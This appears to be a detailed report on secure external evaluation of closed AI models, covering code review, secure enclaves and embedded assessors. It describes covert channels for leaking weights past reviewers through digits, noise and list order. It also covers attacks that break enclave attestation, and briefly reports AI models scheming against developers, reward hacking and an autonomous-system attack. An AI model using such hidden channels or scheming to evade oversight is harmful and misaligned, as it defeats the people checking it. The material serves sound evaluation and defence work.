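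Human approval is weak protection without other safeguards. *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a flaw in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier. The software did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and it ran approved code without properly isolating it from the rest of the server. If a reviewer overlooked a malicious line, the attacker could take control of much more than the approved experiment. Developers should run even approved code in a sandbox that has no access to the network or other files.

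A developer could offer both designs. Most probes and sweeps of interventions would fit a short list, which would leave reviewers more time for the Python scripts that don't.

### How secure data centres check results

Health researchers have used similar arrangements for years. OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on patient records in England, follows the Five Safes framework. As OpenSAFELY describes it, the framework covers whether a project makes good use of the data, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether anyone could identify individuals in the data, whether the setting has the necessary controls, and whether the outputs carry any remaining risk. Reviewers who check outputs can therefore assume that someone has already vetted the project and its staff.

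Researchers write their code using dummy data and store it on GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenSAFELY automatically tests that each new version runs. The platform also publishes the code that ran on patient records, so outsiders can look for mistakes that the reviewers missed. A developer of a closed model could publish approved code in the same way, though evaluators would want to keep their test questions out of it.

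Before anything leaves the secure environment, the researchers remove details that could identify people, and two trained checkers review what remains. If a table shows that two people in a small town have a rare disease, a neighbour might guess who they are. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* recommends hiding such low counts, rounding numbers or merging small categories.

Even when low counts are hidden, someone can still single out a patient by subtracting one table from another. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* made rounding compulsory after checkers found it hard to judge what people could learn by combining releases.

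The checks are fairly quick. *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023), from the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform, covers 447 requests from July 2021 to October 2022. Checkers answered 49% within two days and 91% within seven. For 75 requests, they also recorded how long the work took. About 55% of these took less than ten minutes and about 95% less than 30, but the few that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for almost a third of the checkers' time. A developer should likewise expect a small number of unusual studies to cause much of the work.

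These figures don't measure how often checkers miss something. Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024) report good evidence that researchers make mistakes when they try to protect confidential data. They also warn that checkers may reject harmless results out of caution. Their guide, *Setting up output checking processes*, is based partly on a workshop with staff from 15 organisations. Data services have not agreed on how to measure the quality of the checks.

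The guide assumes that researchers do not deliberately hide information in their results, and considers this reasonable. It recommends two checkers for each output but only one for code. That makes sense for patient data, because a checker can often see a dangerously low count in the table. For model weights, code needs closer review than outputs. A probe accuracy of 0.871 looks equally harmless whether or not the last digit contains hidden data, so the reviewer has to find the leak in the code.

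### What a reviewer can miss

Suppose a researcher submits a sweep of interventions that returns 320 averages with three decimal places. The script could replace the last digit of each average with part of an activation. Each digit can hold about 3.3 bits, so one sweep could carry

320 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1,063 bits

That is enough for 66 entries at 16 bits each, so 151 sweeps could carry a complete activation of 10,000 entries. The averages would be off by less than 0.01, so the results would still look right.

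A clumsy attacker would write a line that obviously overwrites the last digit. A more skilled one might add a small, supposedly random number to each average, claim in a comment that this protects privacy, and calculate the number from an activation in another module. The order of a list can also carry a message. If a script can return the index numbers of twenty features in any order, that order can hold 61 bits.

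The server can close these channels even if no one spots them. It can round results after the researcher's code has finished, generate all random numbers itself and sort every list. It would have to return two decimal places instead of three to remove the hidden digits in the sweep. These rules leave fewer places to hide data, but an attacker can still choose which legitimate-looking statistic to return.

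A developer could measure how well its reviewers detect leaks by planting some in test scripts. If the reviewers caught 18 out of 20, their estimated detection rate would be 90%, although with so few tests the true rate could be as low as about 70%. The developer could use the same scripts to test a language model as a first reader. A model could read every module within minutes, but an attacker with access to the same model could keep rewriting a script until it passed.

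### Waiting for the reviewer

A two-day wait hardly matters for a final result, but exploratory research may need many rounds. Fifteen rounds at two days each take a month, which is too long for an evaluator with less than a week before a model's release. The OpenSAFELY response times also leave out part of the wait, because the first response may be a request for changes. Under the rules of HBS (2026), which gives researchers access to health data in Northern Ireland, checkers reject outputs that are hard to understand, and the researcher must resubmit them.

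On its release form, OpenSAFELY asks researchers to request as little as possible, typically only results for final publication or a few that they need to discuss with others. Researchers can do this because they can view their results inside the secure environment before requesting a release. The same arrangement would protect a closed model less well, because someone who sees a single number on screen, such as the model's hidden width, can remember it far more easily than thousands of patient records.

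Mock models add to the delays because some mistakes appear only on the real model. OpenMined's mock data has the same size, type and columns as the original. A mock model built the same way would reveal the hidden width and the number of layers. If its weights were random, the researcher could check that the code runs, but a lie-detection probe would be right about half the time whether or not the method worked. An open model used as the mock would give more realistic results, but the researcher might still need several runs, each reviewed, to find the right layer on the closed model.

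Reviewers can avoid most of these waits by approving a function together with a range of settings. In OpenMined's proposal, approved code becomes part of the API. A reviewer could approve a probe for any layer and any text from a fixed public collection, and the researcher could then try all 100 layers without asking again. The query budget would still have to cover the combined answers.

Data services are also automating the routine checks. *SACRO* (Oldfield and Green, 2024) describes software that checks common types of output, gives researchers immediate feedback and shows human checkers the results in traffic-light colours. It can accept a statistic, hide the risky parts, reject it or pass on a request for an exception. Green and colleagues expect such software to replace one of the two human checkers for routine results, but it was not yet in use in October 2024.

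OpenMined proposes using differential privacy and other techniques to approve some PySyft requests automatically. But *syft-code-queue*, a related tool for submitting code, has no built-in rules for automatic approval, so a person makes every decision.

Automatic checks still have to account for earlier answers. In the Bennett Institute's *Exploring automated output checking with OpenSAFELY* (2021), the platform's developers asked how software could handle risks that build up over time and across studies. A program that examines one request at a time would approve two averages even if the sets of texts behind them differed by a single text.

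### Who should hold the veto?

A reviewer who understands the code well enough to find a leak will also learn what the researcher is testing. Bucknall and colleagues criticise the flexible query API because the model's owner must see and approve all the audit code. Moving the prompts into a separate encrypted file would hide them, but the reviewer could still see the metric and the layers under study in the code.

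Beers and Toner note that owners could also reject any research question in the deployments of OpenMined's software up to early 2025. They suggest that legislation should require companies to cooperate with important studies, and give the example of a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. It would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

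Narrower grounds for refusal would help even without a law. Green and colleagues advise checkers to look for confidentiality risks and not to judge the quality of the research. When a data provider insists on seeing results before release, they recommend asking whether the provider is worried about confidentiality, improper use of the data or "concerning findings". An AI developer could agree to refuse code only if it might leak protected information, and to give its reasons in writing. The developer should decide before anyone runs the code on the real model, so that the results cannot influence the decision. It could limit any later check of the output to size and format.

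The decision could also go to a neutral intermediary. Bucknall and colleagues suggest one who can see the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary could read the code and confirm to the developer that it returns only 320 averages. Developers may be reluctant to give up control, and the intermediary would need to be impartial and good at finding hidden channels. Data services have found that outside approval can cause long delays, and Green and colleagues expect third parties to be more cautious than the services' own checkers. They recommend training the third parties, agreeing on a strict response time and, where possible, making their opinion advisory. An advisory opinion would not be enough here if the purpose is to take the veto away from the developer.

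As of early 2025, OpenMined was developing features that would hide the researcher's code from the owner, according to Beers and Toner. The owner would then need some other assurance that the code was safe, such as an intermediary's approval or an automated check against a list of permitted operations.

Researchers need assurance too. In OpenMined's simplest setup, they never see the real asset, so they have to trust that the developer ran the approved code on the right model and not on a better-behaved substitute.

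## What do trusted execution environments protect, and what do they leave open?

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, lets a researcher check which code ran on someone else's server. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it, and signs a statement identifying the software inside. Unlike an ordinary server, an enclave can also hide the researcher's test from the developer.

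### From encrypted memory to a released result

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one enclave can keep a developer's weights secret from an evaluator and the evaluator's test prompts secret from the developer.

When the enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. No software, including the cloud company's, can read the key, so a technician who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. The processor destroys the key when the enclave stops. The GPU that runs the model needs similar protection, which NVIDIA first offered with its H100.

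The evaluator also needs attestation, which is evidence that the enclave is running the agreed software and not a program that copies prompts. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next layer before starting it. The processor signs the hashes with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The evaluator sends a random number for the processor to include in the signed report, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

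A hash is of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know what it should be. The evaluator can find out by rebuilding the software from its public source code and hashing the result. This requires a reproducible build, in which everyone who builds the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. Without one, the evaluator can tell whether the software has changed since an earlier check, but not what it does.

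The two sides then release their secrets. The enclave creates its own pair of keys at startup and puts the public one in the signed report, so that each side can set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Each side applies the same rule:

send the data only if the signature is valid, the random number is fresh and every hash matches

The developer sends the weights to the enclave, and the evaluator sends the prompts. Both approve the code, much as in PySyft's ordinary review, and agree on who will receive the result. The enclave runs the code, delivers the result and shuts down. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off early but has no other privileges.

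| Secret | Who could read it on the developer's ordinary server | Who can read it with an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | The developer |
| Test prompts | The developer and the evaluator | The evaluator |
| Results | The developer and the evaluator | Whoever the two sides chose |

If a cloud company owns the server, the enclave should keep all three secrets from it too.

Either side may also want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. A program called syft-restrict checks this. The rule protects the evaluator better than the developer. If only the evaluator receives the result, the developer's hidden code cannot send the prompts out. But the evaluator's hidden code helps to produce the result, and even a function with no network access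 can copy a layer's weights into that result. Trask and colleagues therefore want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that leak the developer's secrets. Such protection is hard to guarantee, because researchers can combine harmless operations to extract those secrets.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal that OpenMined held in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old open model, in place of its own models. The institute used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of confidential tests, so neither side risked a real secret.

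The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a server with an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor that supports SEV-SNP, AMD's enclave technology. Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The team cites a slowdown of less than 5% from the enclave but did not measure it.

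People therefore accounted for almost all the delay, even with only five questions and nothing that had to be kept secret. Participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. The evaluator could see GPT-2's complete architecture, which would be a problem with a closed model. The team suggested using NNsight to let evaluators write code without seeing the architecture.

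### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave

Google DeepMind later used an enclave to protect a real secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the tests on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and Trask and colleagues give the technical details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the MLCommons consortium. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

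AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one 80 GB H100 and an Intel processor that supports TDX, Intel's enclave technology. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its own staff graded. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

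| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 test by AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) |
| Questions | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | AILuminate reserve prompts (private) |
| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and an H100, on Azure | Intel TDX and one H100, on Google Cloud |
| Time | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds for transfer and running | Not reported |
| Overhead | Less than 5%, quoted | Less than 5%, quoted from a 2023 NVIDIA article |
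| What the evaluator received | Model outputs and the full architecture | Full text responses |
| Activations or gradients | None | None |

In the general design, the enclave returns only aggregate metrics, but AVERI received every response in full. The paper reports no scores.

Some of the planned protection was missing. Google could not replace all the proprietary functions in Gemini's code with open-source ones because it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code, and syft-restrict could not check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds because each one takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

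All these gaps favour Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. AVERI had to trust Google for part of the model code, the operating system, the verification and the building that housed the server. The enclave still protected the prompts better than an ordinary API, which receives every prompt in readable form. Google could not add the prompts to its training data by accident, and could read them only by deliberately breaking its own system.

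Attestation alone would not show AVERI whether the weights were the ones Google's customers use. The enclave would also have to hash the weights, and Google would have to prove that its public service runs weights with the same hash. An easier but weaker check would be to send some public prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers.

Neither pilot gave evaluators activations or gradients, although an enclave can run both probes and prompts. The 2024 team ran only ordinary inference, and the 2026 test collected only text. The pilots therefore provide no evidence on how long two organisations would need to agree on an interpretability experiment.

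The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, is now working on the same approach under a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), released on 27 March, says the two organizations will use PySyft and later software for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not name a developer or model, or mention access to internals.

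### What the approved code sends out

An enclave controls who can see a computation, but it delivers whatever the approved code produces. If both sides approve a script that returns the gradient of the logit for "Rome", and that gradient contains 10,000 of the model's weights, the enclave will hide those weights from the cloud company but send them to the evaluator.

An enclave can make such a leak harder to notice. On an ordinary server, the developer can inspect a suspicious result before releasing it, but can't do so if the enclave encrypts results so that only the evaluator can read them. Rounding, minimum numbers of texts and query budgets would then have to be part of the approved code, and attestation would let the developer confirm that these safeguards were in place.

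A query budget also has to persist after the enclave shuts down and loses its memory. The running total therefore has to be stored elsewhere, and someone who controlled that storage could restore an older, lower total. The developer could keep the total if the enclave reported the number of bytes sent out in each session. This would reveal much less than a complete log, which would expose the test that the enclave is meant to hide.

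In AVERI's case, the output posed little risk to the weights. A thousand answers of 300 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can contain at most about 0.6 MB of information. A thousand activations of 10,000 entries each would be 20 MB.

The choice of hardware can reveal an upper limit on a model's size. If Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran entirely in the H100's memory, its weights take up less than 80 GB, so it has fewer than 40 billion weights at 16 bits each, or fewer than 80 billion at 8 bits.

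### Models that need many chips

The terabyte model would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold its weights. Each GPU would need an enclave and an attestation report, and the GPUs would have to encrypt the activations they send one another.

The amount of traffic depends on how the developer divides the model. If each GPU holds a block of whole layers, a token's activation crosses 12 connections. If the developer splits every layer across all the GPUs, the GPUs typically have to combine their results twice per layer, or 200 times per token in a 100-layer model. Overhead measured on a single GPU excludes this traffic, and neither pilot measured it.

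Trask and colleagues call clusters of many machines the next milestone for their method. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model even if the messages were encrypted. So the figure of less than 5% is weak evidence of the overhead of testing a developer's largest model in an enclave.

### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the protections that both pilots relied on. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes TEE.fail, which works on Intel's and AMD's enclaves and undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection. SecurityWeek also covered Battering RAM, a cheaper attack on servers with an older type of memory. In 2026, The Hacker News reported DDRop in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, and two attacks on AMD processors, Mior and Skyfall, in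 *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*.

| Attack | Published | Access the attacker needs | Cost of the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access | $50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under $200 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the server's management and startup software | Not stated |
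| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the server's management software | Not stated |

The chip makers respond differently to software and physical attacks. For Mior and Skyfall, AMD lists fixes dated 12 August, three months before the attacks became public. But customers must get the update from their server's manufacturer, and AMD planned to send manufacturers the firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior.

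AMD and Intel do not claim that their TEEs protect against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also says that these attacks remain out of scope. Both companies said that Battering RAM was out of scope for the same reason.

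AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access, including some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as which parts of memory a program uses. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to a study of side channels in Intel's TDX, describes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope for AMD's own product.

Attacks on attestation are the most worrying for an evaluator. TEE.fail can extract the keys that sign attestation reports, and DDRop on Intel TDX and Mior on AMD can make a malicious machine pass for a trusted one. An evaluator who checked every hash could still send the prompts to the wrong program. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related flaw in a common way of connecting to enclaves, which lets an attacker divert the connection to a compromised machine. Researchers tested seven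 ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others. It is unclear whether the Gemini pilot's connection had the same weakness.

### Trusting the chip maker and the host

Even without an attack, the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, someone could produce valid-looking reports for fake enclaves. The lowest layers of software, such as the processor's microcode, are also closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them to target one evaluator. The signed report lists their versions, so an evaluator can refuse a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

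Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave. That is reassuring if the attacker can only send commands over a network, but the physical attacks need no help from the manufacturer. SecurityWeek lists rogue cloud employees and data-centre technicians among those who might carry them out. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, so it had the physical access and the control over software that DDRop requires, though there is no evidence that it used them to mount an attack.

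Who bears most of the risk therefore depends on who hosts the server. If the developer hosts it, the weights never leave the company and only the prompts depend on the enclave for protection. If the evaluator hosts it, the weights depend on the enclave, and if a neutral cloud company does, both the weights and the prompts do. A benchmark costs much less to replace than a leading model, so it makes sense for the developer to host the server. The evaluator could ask for an independent inspection of the machine and tamper-evident seals, and accept attestation only from that machine's chip.

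### Does the test have to be secret?

In their March 2025 paper, Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets to be effective, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's. They define the problem with sets. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if both of these overlaps contain something:

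P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

For example, the evaluator may need activations that the owner wants to keep private. The owner may need assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and getting it could mean reading prompts that the evaluator wants to keep private.

The argument is convincing for tests that evaluators want to reuse. Bucknall and colleagues mention the ARC-AGI benchmark, whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set because they did not want to send their fully private questions through a company's API. Some developers promise certain customers not to store prompts, but it is unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that the developer keeps it. Trask and colleagues also cite a study that found strong evidence that benchmarks had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

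Researchers have less need to keep a test secret if they will use it only once. If the developer published a hash of the model's weights before seeing the questions, it could not secretly retrain that model on them, though it could still use them to train its next model. The evaluator would still need proof that the answers came from the hashed weights, so an enclave might be useful for verification even if privacy didn't matter. Many studies of internals could work this way, because researchers usually publish their methods anyway and the test material can be public, as with a probe for lies that uses public texts.

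A developer can also game a benchmark using only the scores, without seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the highest scorer. If 27 equally good models took a secret test with a typical random error of one point, the best result would be about two points above the average. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts or publish the results of all of them.

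One objection is that evaluators should work openly so that others can check their quality. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, but think that an official body could accredit evaluators instead, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. In the Gemini pilot, for example, AVERI's staff graded responses that Google could not see, so if they had judged the model unsafe, Google could not have checked the grading without AVERI's help. AVERI could disclose a random sample of prompts and responses after the test, but it would then have to retire those prompts.

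Calling mutual privacy essential for all effective evaluation is therefore an overstatement, but reusable tests do need it. The claim that existing methods neglected evaluators was fair in early 2025. The Gemini pilot has since partly addressed that neglect for text prompts, but not for work on a model's internals. An enclave also can't fix another problem that Bucknall and colleagues raise: evaluations are voluntary, so a developer can walk away if it dislikes the evaluator's terms.

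### Calculating without trusted hardware

Some cryptographic methods could avoid the need to trust a chip maker, but they are still too slow for routine tests of the largest models.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, so the developer could run the model on encrypted prompts and return encrypted answers without being able to read either. But encryption greatly increases the size of the data. In a widely used scheme with typical settings, a block of 32,768 numbers takes up about 25 MB, compared with 64 KB unencrypted at 16 bits each. The server also has to approximate the model's nonlinear steps with additions and multiplications, and regularly refresh the encrypted numbers before errors overwhelm them.

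In secure multi-party computation, two or more computers each hold a share of the data that looks meaningless on its own, and they calculate the result together. SIGMA, a system published in 2024, ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way in 44 seconds. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would take almost an hour per run. An answer of 300 tokens would take 300 runs, or about 12 days, unless the system could reuse earlier work. Newer systems are probably faster, but even one a hundred times faster would take nearly three hours per answer. Some shortcuts also weaken the protection. Li, Wang and colleagues recovered the weights of small models from a service that saved time by showing customers scrambled activations.

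A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 prompts would take about ten days on one such system. The developer also has to know the prompt to produce the proof. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs assumed that the model's owner could see the whole audit.

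## Which safeguards have real access programmes used?

When developers have let outsiders study closed models in depth, they have mostly chosen the people, had them work in the company's offices and made them sign an agreement. This is called embedded assessment, and OpenAI announced the first phase of such a programme in November 2026. These methods are older than noise, query budgets and enclaves, which limit what a server sends to someone the developer doesn't fully trust.

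### From finished models to work inside the company

In the past, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the developer was about to release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reports giving outside assessors early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for o3, a model it released in 2025. It had worked with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes and with private groups, including Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

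Early checkpoints let an evaluator see whether a behaviour became more common during training. But an evaluator who can only prompt a checkpoint sees no more of its internals than one who prompts the finished model. No developer appears to have announced that it lets a government institute read activations or gradients.

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't check the earlier internal use or the procedures.

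In 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic then pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

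Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies the same kind of delay, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before there is a fix.

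### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table summarises the access that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
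| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Model internals |

**Apollo Research** planned to send six people for four months (24 person-months). It set out to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI promised the models and data in the table, records of changes to training, and conversations with its researchers.

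The assessment builds on earlier joint work. Apollo Research had already tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme, and had studied how models behave when they know that someone is testing or watching them. Another joint study looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. It found that as this training progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think the grader wants over what the user asked for. Researchers could not have tracked this change with only the final checkpoint.

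**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, according to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes. It can send prompts to checkpoints and search the records of what the model did during training. The access listed for this phase does not include activations or gradients. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.

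Transluce has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They can also run some of their own tests and software on the available models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally.

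Transluce will see the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers guard this text because competitors can train on it. If Transluce received 100,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the transcripts would contain at most about 1 GB of information, or 0.1% of the size of the terabyte model in earlier sections. A budget meant to protect the weights might well allow that much, but half a billion tokens of raw reasoning would help anyone who wanted to imitate the model.

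**Goodfire** is the only one of the four whose task, as OpenAI describes it, is to analyse model internals. Its interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI using Goodfire's own software, so they would not have to download the activations. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The assessor with the clearest access to internals is therefore also the one whose work is mainly for the developer, which makes the programme weaker evidence that an independent critic could get the same access.

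Anthropic has also let METR examine its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent METR report on how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up the development of new models. The report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Questions like these are mostly about the company's research process, so an assessor can learn a lot from records and interviews and may not need activations.

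### Ten safeguards and one set of terms

Transluce's terms let us check an embedded assessment against the safeguards in earlier sections. The last column gives an example of each safeguard from another programme.

| Safeguard | Transluce at OpenAI | Used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-only output | No, staff read individual transcripts | EleutherAI's search of a private training set |
| Noise | Not mentioned | The Christchurch Call audit |
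| Query budget | Not mentioned | The Christchurch Call audit (a privacy budget) |
| Logging | Not mentioned | Anthropic's commercial service, against distillation |
| Code review | Not mentioned | The Christchurch Call audit |
| Enclave | Not mentioned | The Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite pilot |
| On-site work | Yes, on devices from OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Vetting | Yes, OpenAI approves each person | US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers |
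| Contract | Yes | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| Review before publication | Yes, OpenAI can request redactions | Apollo Research at OpenAI |

All the safeguards that Transluce describes concern the place, the people or the contract. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest before approving them. It provides the devices and a temporary workspace and pays for the computing power. Transluce and its staff accept no payment.

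OpenAI may well use some of the other safeguards too. A company that supplies the devices can log every command on them, and OpenAI very likely does. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on a secure on-site environment. The other sections cover scope, oversight and disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and publication. Cooling-off periods usually stop someone from moving straight into a job where they could use what they have learned. Most of these sections are also about people and agreements.

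Technical safeguards were used mainly in programmes where the researcher worked remotely. That makes sense, since noise and aggregate-only output are meant to make an answer safe to send. If the answer stays on the developer's device, the developer can let a researcher look at a single activation and decide later what the report may include. OpenSAFELY treats patient records in much the same way.

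### Does working on site allow deeper access?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, argued in September 2026 that embedded work permits deeper access under stronger security. Earlier sections support this. Circuit tracing and debugging, which fail under an aggregate-only rule, are possible on site because researchers can read as many individual values as they like. They also don't have to wait for someone to review each new script, and they can ask the engineers why a result looks odd.

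Security improves most against large thefts. Suppose an assessor secretly photographed a screen that showed 2,000 numbers at a time. One activation with 10,000 entries would take five photographs, and fifty million activations, which together are as large as the terabyte model, would take 250 million photographs. Stolen passwords would also be less useful if the accounts worked only on devices inside the building, because an intruder would still have to reach one of those devices.

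Small secrets, such as the number of layers or a training method, are easier to take because people can remember them. An embedded assessor is also likely to see many more of them than a remote one, because they appear in source code, documents and conversations. Apollo Research acknowledges that closely inspecting how a developer trains its leading models requires "access to some of the most sensitive IP in the world". Device policies cannot stop people from remembering what they read, so protection depends on vetting, confidentiality agreements and cooling-off periods.

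Query budgets can't protect small secrets either. On-site work therefore protects the weights about as well as a remote interface that returns only rounded averages, and protects the design less well, but it allows much more research. It protects the weights better than a remote interface that returns raw activations. Whether GovAI's conclusion holds depends on which of these remote interfaces is used for comparison. No developer currently seems to offer outsiders either kind for its leading models.

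Having the same specialists assess several companies also conflicts with security. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can gather expertise in one place and spread the effort across developers, which works only if such assessments become normal. But a team that studies rival companies, as METR has with Anthropic and OpenAI, carries knowledge from one to the next. Even without intending harm, its staff may reveal how a competitor solved a problem just by asking "have you tried measuring it this way?"

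These safeguards do little to protect the evaluator's secrets. OpenAI could read any of Transluce's own tests that are run on devices OpenAI provides, and the announcement doesn't describe anything that would prevent this. Working on-site also doesn't lower the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation data, which Hurel and colleagues rated as high. This lack of protection is tolerable if Transluce is mainly reviewing OpenAI's tests. It would be more serious for a private benchmark that an evaluator wanted to reuse, and the enclave pilots are a better model for that case.

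### The developer decides what assessors see

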